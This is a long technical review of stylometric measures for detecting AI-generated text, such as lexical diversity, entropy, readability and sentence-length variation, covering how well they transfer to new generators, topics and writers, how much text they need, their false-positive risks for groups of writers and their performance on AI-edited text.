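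Since style alone beat ModernBERT alone, it probably adds something to ModernBERT's score on these texts. The comparison has no version with only the other two parts, so we don't know how much style adds to them together. The test also includes machine texts that the researchers had altered to evade detection, but no altered human texts, so the style measures might partly be picking up the alterations.

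In *StyleDecipher*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2025) measured style by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each text and comparing the rewrite with the original, using shared n-grams, edit distance and the similarity of learned representations. A model tends to change its own kind of text less than it changes human text. The average AUC over four kinds of text was about 0.89, against 0.87 for RAIDAR, an earlier detector that also relies on rewriting. Li and colleagues swapped one text representation for another but didn't remove any feature to measure its contribution, and none of the features is a document-level measure like mean sentence length or type-token ratio, so their results neither support nor contradict the replication.

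Some feature sets mix style with predictability. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) lists 62 handcrafted features for use with neural detectors, eight of them based on perplexity, so a gain from the whole set wouldn't show that the style measures had helped. *Unveiling Large Language Models Generated Texts* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, though on paraphrased and edited text. Adding readability and style features to its two neural components raised accuracy from 0.8839 to 0.8856.

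### Where could style still help?

Neural detectors make so few errors on familiar kinds of text that a style measure can improve them very little. In *Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025) trained a logistic regression on representations from a small language model, which they did not train further. This simple system misclassified only about 20 of PAN's 3,589 development texts. A style measure that corrected half of those errors would raise accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

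Style measures have more room to help where predictability doesn't separate human from machine text well. In *The Influence of the Perplexity Score in the Detection of Machine-generated Texts*, Gutiérrez Megías, Ureña-López and Martínez Cámara found that a perplexity score helped a neural detector, but differences among language models limited the benefit. Text from LLaDA, the diffusion model described earlier, is an extreme case. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, it had almost the same perplexity as human text, and detectors designed for ordinary left-to-right models often missed it.

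LLaDA's text had a slightly less varied vocabulary, however, so a detector that used both lexical diversity and predictability might catch some of it. The study proposes combining several kinds of measure in future work, so the size of any gain is still unknown.

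## Which measures still work on new topics, new generators and new writers?

Lexical diversity and word entropy have the best record of staying informative when the generator or the kind of writing changes. But most of the evidence comes from classifiers that researchers trained separately for each case. A detector in use has fixed weights and a fixed threshold, which can fail on new text even if human and machine writing still differ on the measures it uses.

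### Eight generators and five kinds of text

Shan and colleagues collected 4,998 human texts of five kinds: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit short stories. Eight models whose weights anyone can download each wrote about 1,000 texts of each kind. The researchers trained a logistic regression on their 14 style measures, using balanced samples, and averaged the results of ten runs. None of the classifiers used word frequencies, so the results show how well style measures work alone but not what they would add to a word-based detector.

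One classifier covering all five kinds of text was 91.7% accurate. Five separate classifiers, one for each kind, did slightly better, from 92.6% for abstracts to 95.8% for stories. The table shows the accuracy for each generator, first for the combined classifier and then for the separate ones.

| Generator | All five | Abstracts | Reddit answers | Stories | WikiHow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
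| Gemma 3 12B | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% | 84.2% | 87.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
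| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.5% | 90.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

In each family, the larger model was harder to detect, although the difference for Gemma was negligible. GPT-OSS 120B stands out because its five separate classifiers averaged 90.2%, while the combined classifier reached 79.5%, even though each separate classifier had about a fifth as much training text. The most likely reason is that no single set of weights suits all five kinds of text. For example, a high diversity score may be normal in a human-written abstract but unusual in a human-written WikiHow guide. If weights fitted to all five kinds of text score about ten points lower, weights fitted to one kind would probably do even worse on another.

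The abstracts may be a special case because the paper's sample prompt is an instruction to rephrase an existing abstract, so the generated texts could be closer to paraphrases than to free writing. That might partly explain why GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 72B were hardest to detect in abstracts.

Shan and colleagues also collected 2,500 texts from each of two commercial models. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. To test the effect of sampling temperature, they had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, write 1,000 new texts at each of three settings. At 0.7, accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 97.8% in the main experiment, which used the same setting. The lower accuracy for the commercial models may therefore not mean that they write more like people than the open models do.

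According to the paper, the two figures aren't comparable because the temperature test used a fixed set of 1,000 prompts. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, since the separate classifiers in the table had about as many texts from the same model and were right at least 96% of the time. Something else in the set-up must have differed, and it may also have lowered the scores for the two commercial models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect, reducing accuracy from 82.2% to 79.5%.

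### Which measures stay important?

The importance ranking mentioned earlier comes from 14 tests. One used all the texts, five used a single kind of text, and eight used a single generator. Lexical diversity, which Shan and colleagues measure as the plain type-token ratio (TTR), ranked in the top five in 13 tests, and entropy did so in 12.

Ranking in the top five of 14 is not a demanding standard, and the size of the effect varied widely. Shuffling lexical diversity lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B, 29 for abstracts, 4 for WikiHow and 0 for GPT-OSS 120B. Shuffling entropy lowered it by 29 points for Gemma 27B and 0 for abstracts. Other measures mattered a lot in one or two cases. Lexical density, the share of content words, was the most important measure for Reddit answers (32 points) and WikiHow (20 points) but made almost no difference for abstracts or stories.

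Parse depth and the two readability scores, Gunning Fog and Linsear Write, each accounted for no more than 4 points in the tests on single generators or kinds of text, except for Gunning Fog on GPT-5.4-mini, where it ranked second.

The two leading measures, lexical diversity and entropy, ranked lower for the generators that were hardest to detect. Lexical diversity was outside the top five for GPT-OSS 120B, and entropy was outside the top five for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The top measure for GPT-5.4-mini was the share of characters that are consonants. The character total includes spaces, digits and punctuation, so the share rises when words are long and falls when a text has many symbols or line breaks. The measure may therefore partly reflect formatting, which a user can change in seconds.

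### Could text length explain the result?

The human Wikipedia and WikiHow texts were whole web pages. The sample prompts asked the models for about 250 to 300 words, and the software cut off their output at 1,024 tokens. Because TTR falls as a text grows, long human pages would have a low TTR even if their authors used words the same way the models did.

The two controls described earlier mostly rule this out. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the word and sentence counts were removed, and also within each quarter of the texts when they were grouped by length. Lexical diversity was the most important measure in all four quarters. Entropy's importance was highest in the shorter texts and dropped in the longest quarter.

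The longest quarter is the weakest evidence because it has no upper limit on length. A human page in it could still be several times as long as anything the models wrote, which may be why accuracy was highest there. The researchers also dropped the longest tenth of the texts from each generator and from the human set, and accuracy stayed at 91.6%.

### Stable rankings are not accuracy on new text

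Shan and colleagues tested whether the rankings depended on any one generator by training eight classifiers, each with a different generator left out. They then trained five more, each with one of the five kinds of text left out. The rankings of the measures had an average correlation of 0.92 across the first eight classifiers and 0.83 across the other five, where 1 means an identical order. Ten of the 14 measures kept the same sign in all 13 classifiers, so a high value on any of the ten always counted towards the same verdict, human or machine.

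After leaving out a generator or kind of text, the researchers tested each classifier only on those that remained, so these figures don't measure accuracy on unseen generators or kinds of text.

High correlations were also likely because any two of the eight classifiers shared six of their seven generators. Rankings from classifiers trained on a single generator or a single kind of text agreed much less, with a median correlation of 0.43. The lowest correlation, −0.55, was between the classifier trained on abstracts and the one trained on GPT-OSS 120B, so measures that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other.

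Even perfectly stable rankings wouldn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a detector uses only TTR, and each group of texts stays close to these invented averages:

| Kind of text | Human TTR | Machine TTR | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Reports | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

TTR separates human from machine text perfectly in both rows, and the difference is in the same direction. But a detector using the threshold from emails would label every report as human, and one using the threshold from reports would label every email as machine-written. Either would be right half the time on a balanced set. Retraining on the new kind of text or moving the threshold would solve the problem, but both require labelled examples that the user may not have.

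Detectors tested on new text without retraining have had mixed results. A detector using the 284 measures of El Attar and colleagues, described above, lost only about two points of macro F1 on new kinds of text from new generators. But the grammar-and-style classifier that Skurla and colleagues trained without predictability scores did worse than guessing on English news and reviews.

### Features that disappear when the topic changes

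A feature can also fail because it stops occurring. Condrey, who works for WritersLogic, a company in this business, studied the problem in a separate PAN 2026 task, which was to classify worked solutions as written by a person or a model. All the training texts were about mathematics, but 84% of the test texts came from business, finance, coding and other fields absent from training.

Condrey calculated a "fire rate" for each feature, which is the share of texts where the feature's value differs from its default. The last column of the table gives the gap between human and machine texts in standard deviations.

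| Feature | Fire rate, training | Fire rate, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker "Final Answer:" | 93.6% | 0% | 2.12 |
| Text opens with "The" | 70% | about 5% | 1.54 |
| Answer in a mathematical box | 99% | 29.3% | 0.91 |
| Variation in sentence length | 98% | 97% | 0.75 |
| Yule's K | 100% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Heaps' exponent | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |

The features with the largest gaps were the ones that disappeared. The phrase "Final Answer:" was specific to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, so it didn't help the classifier judge an essay on finance. Vocabulary measures such as Yule's K can be calculated for any text, and Condrey calls them "domain-invariant", arguing that they measure how a text was produced rather than its content.

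The fire rates don't justify that label. Having a value in every text is a weak requirement, since even a count of letters would meet it. A measure is useful on new topics only if human and machine texts still differ on it. Condrey's table gives only one gap between human and machine texts for each feature, apparently from the training texts, so it doesn't show whether any gap remained when the topic changed.

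The classifier's scores suggest that much of the difference did not carry over. Condrey removed five features that never occurred in the test texts and added seven vocabulary measures. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the reported gains.

| Boosted-tree classifier | Macro F1, validation | Macro F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| First version, with generator-specific features | 0.97 | 0.69 |
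| Without the vocabulary measures | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| With the vocabulary measures | 0.886 | 0.690 |

The vocabulary measures raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. The validation texts were about mathematics, like the training texts, so a developer who looked only at them would have seen a large improvement that hardly existed elsewhere. After the whole redesign, the detector's test score was the same as before, though the validation score had become a more accurate estimate of its performance, which is useful.

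Mathematics may have made the problem worse. A worked solution repeats symbols and variable names, which affects Yule's K and Heaps' exponent whether a person or a model wrote it. Cut-offs learned from such texts would be of little use for classifying a business case study.

Condrey had more success asking language models to judge the solutions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B together scored 0.72, and a calibrated combination that included the boosted trees scored 0.75. The trees' 30 features may have added something to the two models' judgements, but calibration could also explain the small gain. The final system combined two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and used the trees only when they disagreed. It scored 0.85 and came first of nine teams. Condrey doesn't report a score for either Claude model alone or for a different way of settling disagreements, so the trees' contribution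 is unknown.

The fire rate is still a good first check, because a feature that never occurs in the new texts can't help. Condrey also proposes a rule that needs no test data, which is to distrust any feature whose definition refers to a particular generator, output format or topic. This rule treats a count of "delve" as risky, but not average sentence length.

Many readily available features fail the rule, including those in *SV-Detect* (2026). As a baseline for its neural detector, *SV-Detect* trained a logistic regression on simple patterns such as long dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, connectives like "Moreover" and leftover labels from the prompt. On texts like those in training, the baseline's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 for one public collection, MIRAGE, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for another, DetectRL. Pasting a text into another program can change its quotation marks and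 remove its bold type, so part of this signal could disappear even if the wording stays the same. Neural detectors can also rely on such patterns, since those with the most weight in the regression overlapped substantially with the words that the paper's neural detector had picked out.

### What happened in the 2026 contest?

PAN's main detection task tested new generators more than new topics. According to the PAN task page, the test set would include new models and unknown disguises, but its texts would be "from the same domain" as the training texts. Those were essays, news and fiction, and the models were instructed to imitate a particular human author. Condrey presents the result as evidence that the 44 style measures transfer across genres, but the contest didn't include any new genres.

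The table shows some entries from the final leaderboard, which Thorat reprints, and a second detector that Thorat tested, based on the neural network DeBERTa. The F1 scores are for the machine class.

| System | AUC | F1 | C@1 | Mean of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Thorat's ModernBERT with corrected scores | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| mdok, the 2025 winner, as a baseline | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.968 |
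| Condrey's combined system | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| Thorat's DeBERTa | 0.989 | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.882 |
| Compression baseline | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.783 | 0.814 |
| Every text labelled as machine-written | 0.500 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.728 |

The last row is the baseline, a detector that calls everything machine-written. It is right 74.9% of the time because about three-quarters of the test texts came from models. A detector can therefore reach an F1 of 0.856 on this set without distinguishing machine text from human text.

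Condrey's system scored well above that level and above the compression baseline, which compares texts by how well they compress, but far below the best neural detectors. Style measures were only one of its four kinds of evidence. The 11 configurations Condrey submitted differed in which classifiers they used and how they combined them, but not in whether they used the style measures, so the contest doesn't show whether those measures helped or hurt the system.

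A comparison with word counts would be more informative, but the leaderboard has no entry for PAN's TF-IDF baseline. On the validation texts, that baseline had a mean score of 0.978, against 0.877 for Binoculars and 0.786 for the compression method. Without its score on the 2026 test, we can't tell whether any system with style measures did better than the baseline's thousand n-grams.

New generators and disguises seem to have hurt Condrey's system. Condrey reports that the same configuration scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts and had an AUC of 0.891 in 2026. The 2025 winner, mdok, did much better on the new texts, with a mean score of 0.968, and only two teams scored higher.

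Thorat's DeBERTa detector illustrates the threshold problem. Its AUC of 0.989 equals the winner's, so it ranked the texts about as well. But at the fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1 was lower than that of a detector that labels everything as machine-written. The same detector had done well on the 2025 test texts, with a mean score of 0.977. In 2026 it still separated human from machine texts, but the scores it gave them had shifted.

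Recalibrating the scores can help, but a correction learned from one set of texts may not transfer to others. Thorat's correction raised ModernBERT's mean from 0.960 to 0.974 on the main test. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes PAN's partner contest, ELOQUENT, whose teams produce texts meant to fool the detectors. On those texts, the correction lowered the mean from 0.920 to 0.911. It improved the overall score on only six of 12 other collections.

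### New writers and false accusations

These tests vary the generators far more than the human writers. Shan and colleagues used ten generators in all, but they didn't divide the human texts by the writers' first language, age or education. The PAN leaderboard has no such breakdown either. A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group, and when a student is accused, the rate for that student's group matters more than the average.

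Judging by the comparisons of human groups in earlier sections, a detector limited to the four lexical-diversity measures of Kendro and colleagues would probably treat native and non-native speakers of English alike, at least on essays like those in that study. The comparisons also give no reason to expect a detector that uses only variation in sentence length to falsely flag autistic writers more often than non-autistic writers.

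Other measures could carry more risk of mistaking people for machines. The results of Dentella and colleagues suggest that people who write in an impersonal, encyclopedic way may resemble a machine in their function words, and many professions teach the dense, noun-heavy style that instruction-tuned models tend to produce. Predictability features can count against people writing in a second language, because someone who keeps to common words and familiar phrases will tend to produce predictable text, which raises the machine score on those features. Lexical diversity would instead push the score of a writer with a narrow vocabulary towards human. Whether a detector is unfair to second-language writers therefore depends on which features it uses and how heavily it weights them.

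A rough calculation shows how much a modest difference between groups can matter. In the corpus of Shan and colleagues, the average lexical diversity of machine texts was two standard deviations above that of human texts. Suppose a detector uses only this measure, human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5% of all human texts. The detector then catches about 64% of machine texts. The table shows the results for groups of people whose average differs from the overall human average. The last column assumes that a model wrote one in 20 of the texts each group hands in.

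| Group's average diversity | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 2% | 68% |
| Same as the human average | 5% | 40% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 13% | 21% |
| One standard deviation higher | 26% | 11% |

The chance that a flagged text is machine-written depends on which group the writer belongs to. It is two in five in the second row of the table and about one in nine in the last row. A teacher who treated both flags alike would mostly be accusing honest students from the group with the richer vocabulary.

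Repeated flags on the same writer are less convincing than they seem. Style measures are supposed to capture lasting habits, so a person whose habits resemble a machine's will keep setting off the detector, and a second flag on the same student may only reflect how that student writes. A writer whose honest texts each have a 5% chance of being flagged has a 19% chance of at least one flag in four essays. If the chance is 26% per text, that rises to 70%.

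Detectors in practice combine several measures, which can work considerably better than using one. In one test set, the classifier of Shan and colleagues caught 91% of the machine texts at a threshold that flagged 5% of the human texts, and 80% at a threshold that flagged 1%. But those thresholds were set using the test texts themselves. A school that adopted one of them would get the same false positive rate only if its students' scores were distributed like those of the human-written Wikipedia pages, abstracts and Reddit posts in the corpus.

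It is safer to measure the false positive rate on texts known to be human-written, from the people whose writing the detector will check, such as essays from before chatbots were available. This takes more texts than a single class can supply. If a detector flags 5 of 100 such essays from one group, the true rate for that group could be from about 2% to 11%.

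## How much text do these measures need?

The amount of text needed depends on the measure. The punctuation of a single tweet can help a detector, but recognising an author by function words may take thousands of words. The main obstacle to using short texts is sampling error, the chance difference between a measure's value in one text and its long-run average for that writer.

### How large is the error in a short text?

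Suppose a word makes up a share p of everything a person writes. In a text of N words, the standard error of its share (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N), if its occurrences are independent. The table gives this error in percentage points.

| Share of the writer's words | 100 words | 250 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
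| 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as much text. If the word in the first row made up 6% of a model's words instead of 5%, it would take about 1,900 words of text for that gap to be twice the standard error. At Hamilton's rate for "upon", shown in the last row, about three-quarters of his 100-word passages would not contain the word, so its absence from a short note is very weak evidence about who wrote it.

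Combining measures lets detectors work with less text. If human and machine texts differ by half a standard deviation on one measure, the best threshold classifies 60% of a balanced set correctly. With 16 independent measures of this kind, the combined gap is 0.5 × √16 = 2 standard deviations and the accuracy is 84%. Real measures are correlated, so combining them improves accuracy less.

Sentence measures are calculated from fewer values, since a text of 100 words has only about five sentences. If sentence lengths follow a bell curve, the standard deviation calculated from five sentences has a typical error of about a third of its true value, compared with a tenth for 50 sentences. Changing one sentence can nearly double the result. Sentences of 12, 18, 22, 15 and 28 words have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.29, but lengthening the last one to 45 words raises the CV to 0.53.

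Short texts also look more uniform than they should. With five sentences, the usual formula, which divides by the number of sentences, underestimates the standard deviation by 16% on average. A detector that treats uniform sentences as a sign of a machine would therefore be slightly biased against people who write short texts.

The human abstracts described earlier had an average CV of 0.334 and Llama's had 0.307. A text would need nearly 400 sentences to bring the error in its CV down to half of that gap. Readability scores need less text but are still imprecise. If sentence lengths have a standard deviation of 7 words, the error in mean sentence length alone shifts the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 1.2 years in a five-sentence text and 0.4 years in a 50-sentence one.

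### Why real texts are noisier

These calculations treat words and sentences as independent draws, but in real writing similar ones cluster together. Someone describing a holiday may use "I" in every sentence about the journey and then not at all while describing the hotel. If the 5% word always occurred in pairs, the standard error in 100 words would be 3.1 points instead of 2.2. Sentence lengths cluster too, for example when a story moves from description to dialogue.

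*Does size matter?* (Eder, 2015) found evidence of this in authorship attribution. Samples of words picked at random from a book worked much better than continuous passages of the same size. A random sample draws on the whole book, whereas a passage may reflect a single scene. The shortest sample that gave stable results was about 2,500 words for Latin prose and 5,000 for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian. Other classifiers and other features, such as character sequences and parts of speech, had different success rates but needed about as much text.

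The minimum also depends on the book. Eder (2017), in *Short samples in authorship attribution*, tested how often a classifier named the right author from random words taken from each of 100 English novels by 33 authors. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough for Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many others, but no sample of Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* was long enough. The classifier generally needed longer samples when it used a shorter word list. A continuous passage would probably need more than 2,000 words, because these samples were random words.

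Choosing between a person and a machine is easier than choosing among 33 novelists, so detection may need much less text. Kendro and colleagues classified 97% of their test essays correctly with only four of their six diversity indices, and most of the essays were only a few hundred words long.

### Do style measures help with tweets?

Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) tested much shorter texts in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*. They collected human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, then trained three sizes of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, to write tweets like them. They gave the detectors 1, 5, 10 or 20 tweets at a time, either all human-written or all machine-written.

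The style measures covered phraseology (such as the number of words and the mean and standard deviation of sentence length), punctuation, and what the researchers call linguistic diversity (moving-average TTR and Flesch reading ease). In one test, boosted trees used either these measures or a bag of words (counts of single words). In another, a small network used both the measures and RoBERTa's representation of the text. The table shows accuracy.

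| Detector | 1 tweet | 5 tweets | 10 tweets | 20 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, bag of words | 71.8% | 81.9% | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Trees, style measures | 77.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa and style measures | 87.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 99.2% |

With the same type of classifier, style measures beat the bag of words by 5.3 points on single tweets but by only 0.7 on sets of 20. A likely reason is that a tweet uses so few words that nearly all of its thousands of word counts are zero, whereas every tweet has a length and some pattern of punctuation. If so, style measures are most useful where word counts are sparse. But a bag of words is a weaker baseline than well-tuned n-grams that include punctuation, and the study includes no classifier that combines words and style measures without RoBERTa.

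Adding style measures to RoBERTa raised accuracy by 6.8 points for one tweet and 1.1 points for 20, but it removed 35% of the errors for one tweet and 58% for 20. The gain in points was smaller for 20 tweets because RoBERTa alone made fewer errors on the longer sets. The share of errors removed therefore doesn't support Kumarage and colleagues' conclusion that style helps most when there is little text. The estimate for 20 tweets is also less precise, because the researchers built 5,000 ÷ N sets of N tweets, which gives only 250 sets of 20.

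The gain was smaller on single tweets from TweepFake, a public collection, where accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. Some of the improvement may come from text length, since the measures include word and sentence counts. The generators are far weaker than current chatbots, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Punctuation and phraseology measures were more important than diversity and readability measures. The researchers suspect that diversity and readability measures need longer texts, which is plausible, but they didn't test this directly. Moving-average TTR usually uses a 50-word window, and many tweets are shorter than that.

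Short texts are still a problem for detectors, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field. Przystalski et al. and Shan et al. found that style measures work well on texts of a few hundred words, but their results don't show how well the measures would work on a single tweet from a recent model.

### Minimum lengths for diversity measures

Because TTR falls as a text grows, researchers have tested which diversity measures stay stable in short texts. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, Kyle, Sung and colleagues used interviews with 793 Japanese learners of English. They cut each speaker's first 400 words into pieces of 50 to 400 words and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with piece length. They treated a correlation below 0.1 as negligible.

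| Measure | Correlation with length, 50–115 words | Correlation with length, 190–255 words | Stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average TTR, 50-word window | below 0.001 | 0.009 | 50 words |
| MTLD, threshold 0.72 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 50 words |
| Maas's index | 0.158 | 0.017 | 120 words |
| HD-D | 0.204 | 0.098 | 190 words |
| Root TTR | 0.707 | 0.251 | never |
| TTR (size of the correlation) | 0.751 | 0.298 | never |

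Maas's index is another logarithmic correction of TTR. The minimum text lengths for Maas's index and HD-D apply only when the texts differ in length by no more than about 65 words. Over the range from 50 to 400 words, HD-D's correlation with length was 0.505.

Kyle and colleagues cite a smaller study of 38 speakers in which MTLD became stable only at 100 words. *PSI-Bench* also sets its minimum at 100 words, which is the safer choice until there is more evidence from ordinary writing.

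In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen disputes this way of testing. A conclusion that repeats the introduction lowers the variety of a whole essay, but the repetition disappears when the essay is cut into pieces. HD-D covers the whole text, so its score can change because the variety itself has changed. When Bestgen instead built shorter samples from words spread across the whole text, HD-D hardly changed with length.

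HD-D may describe each text accurately and still give different scores to a 100-word post and a 400-word post by the same person, because the longer post covers more subject matter. A detector would need to adjust for that difference or compare only texts of similar length.

A measure can be stable on average but imprecise for a single text. In 188 learners' essays, the mean moving-average TTR was 0.774 for 60-word pieces and 0.775 for 240-word texts. Yet Bestgen found that the order of individual essays often changed with length, so that one was less varied than another at 60 words but more varied at 120. Changing the window size also altered the ranking.

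Moving-average TTR has a further weakness in texts only slightly longer than its window. A 60-word text has eleven 50-word windows. The 40 words in the middle fall in all eleven, while the first and last words fall in only one each. Because of this unequal weighting, Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, questions its use for measuring a text's overall diversity.

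### What several texts by one writer add

Averaging over several texts partly cancels out chance errors. The speakers in the interviews did three tasks, using about 140 to 190 words on average for each. Differences between speakers explained about 28% of the variation in moving-average TTR, and differences between tasks explained 1%. Most of the rest was variation among the same speaker's answers. If that pattern held for more answers, differences between speakers would explain about 80% of the variation in ten-answer averages. Differences between people and models may be larger than those among learners of English, so a detector might need fewer texts.

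A writer's earlier texts also provide a personal baseline. Suppose the essays in a class average 18 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and a new essay averages 20. That is normal for the class. But if ten earlier essays by the same student averaged 14, with a standard deviation of 2, the new essay is three standard deviations above the student's average. A different assignment could also explain the change.

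Kumarage and colleagues used this idea to find where a machine took over from a person in a series of 25 tweets. They tracked each style measure from tweet to tweet and looked for a place where at least 15% of the measures changed abruptly at the same point. The method found the exact position in 82% of the series, compared with 80% for a detector that combined RoBERTa with style measures. With 250 series, that difference could easily be due to chance.

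Several texts by the same writer also show how much that writer varies, which a single text can't. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* uses this variation. Each human writer in the study had written research abstracts, Reddit posts or news articles over at least five consecutive years. For each text, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini wrote a counterpart of similar length on the same topic.

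The researchers averaged each measure by year, took the size of each change from one year to the next, and divided the standard deviation of the changes by their mean. If a writer's sentences average 15, 16, 22, 21 and 20 words over five years, the changes are 1, 6, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2.25 and their standard deviation is 2.5, so the score is 1.11. A writer whose average changes by exactly two words every year scores 0, because the score measures how irregular the changes are, not how large.

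A random forest used this score for 20 features: nine measures of style and readability, six of sentiment, and five estimates of personality traits. It classified 93.6% of the series correctly, compared with 75% for always answering "machine". Removing the scores for text length, sentence length, word length, TTR and two readability formulas lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, to 90.7%. (The paper's figure of 3.2 is the fall as a percentage of the original accuracy.) The share of human series classified correctly fell further, from 81% to 71%.

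The six scores therefore added some information beyond sentiment, personality estimates and the shares of verbs, function words and content words. Neither version of the forest used word statistics, so the test doesn't show what the scores would add to them.

The full forest recognised 77% of the human series of abstracts (five texts each), 89% of the Reddit series (about ten texts on average) and all of the news series (up to five texts a year for as long as eleven years). These results are consistent with more texts helping, but the kind of writing also differed.

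Some of the results need checking. In a separate test, the forest distinguished people from GPT-4o mini with 100% accuracy, even though an author with five abstracts has only four yearly changes. A perfect score from such noisy values could mean that the researchers collected or processed the human and machine texts differently. Giving the models summaries of their earlier output hardly affected accuracy, but the prompt also told them to keep their style consistent, which would discourage the variation the researchers were looking for.

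### Usable lengths

The table gives the rough minimum text length at which values from each family of measures become reasonably stable or informative. At these lengths, one measure is still not enough to determine who wrote a text. The figures for the sentence measures come from the calculations above, because there seem to be no direct tests. There is also no good evidence for a minimum length for parse depth or other grammatical measures.

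| Measures | Text needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and simple counts | Some information in one tweet | Kumarage and colleagues, with old generators |
| Moving-average TTR and MTLD | 50 words, or more safely 100 | Kyle and colleagues; *PSI-Bench* |
| Maas's index | 120 words, for texts of similar length | Kyle and colleagues |
| HD-D | 190 words, for texts of similar length | Kyle and colleagues |
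| TTR and root TTR | No safe minimum unless all texts have the same length | Kyle and colleagues |
| Readability | About 50 sentences for an error of roughly half a school year | Calculation |
| Variation in sentence length | About 50 sentences for an error of 10% | Calculation |
| Function-word profile | About 2,000 to 5,000 words to pick one author from many; probably less for human or machine | Eder |
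| Variation from year to year | At least five texts over five years | Shortest series in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* |

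## Do the measures work on text that AI has only edited?

Style measures are good at telling AI-edited text from fully generated text, but they often misclassify edited text as untouched human writing. This matters because about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change the user's own text, including by critiquing or translating it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as a reason to build detectors for edited text.

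Most detectors are trained only on human text and fully generated text, so their training data contains no AI-edited drafts. Thai and colleagues tested several on a mixture of human, edited and generated texts. Binoculars separated the human texts from the rest with 68.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.814. A detector that labelled every text as AI would get the same scores if 68.6% of the texts involved AI, so Binoculars probably did this.

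### How much did the models change?

Shan and colleagues had three of their eight models edit 1,000 human texts, 200 of each of their five kinds. They used 31 prompts in eight categories, such as grammar, tone and concision, and asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. Setting aside 20 source texts for training classifiers left 273,420 edited versions.

They measured the actual amount of change with the edit ratio:

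edit ratio = word-level edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer version.

The edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. The edit ratio divides that distance by the number of words in the longer version. Suppose a model changes "The bus was late again and I got wet" to "The bus was late once more and I got soaked". That takes two substitutions and one insertion, and the longer version has ten words, so the ratio is 0.3. The ratio can exaggerate a change of order, since swapping the two halves of a text can give a ratio of 1 even though every word is kept.

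The models usually changed more than the researchers asked. A third of the requests were for a 30% change, yet only 12% of the edited texts had a ratio below 0.4, and 53% had one above 0.6. Only one of the 31 prompts was limited to correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation. The results are therefore much better evidence about heavy rewriting than about proofreading.

### What editing does to vocabulary

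For each measure, Shan and colleagues took the average change from the human text to its edited version and divided it by the standard deviation of the changes, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly (d = 0.24) and lowered entropy (d = −0.28), whereas generation raises both. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means that diversity rose in about 59% of the edits.

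The appendix gives figures for each category of edit. The table shows d for three of the measures, starting with the categories that lengthened the text.

| Kind of edit | Prompts | Word count | Lexical diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding detail | 6 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
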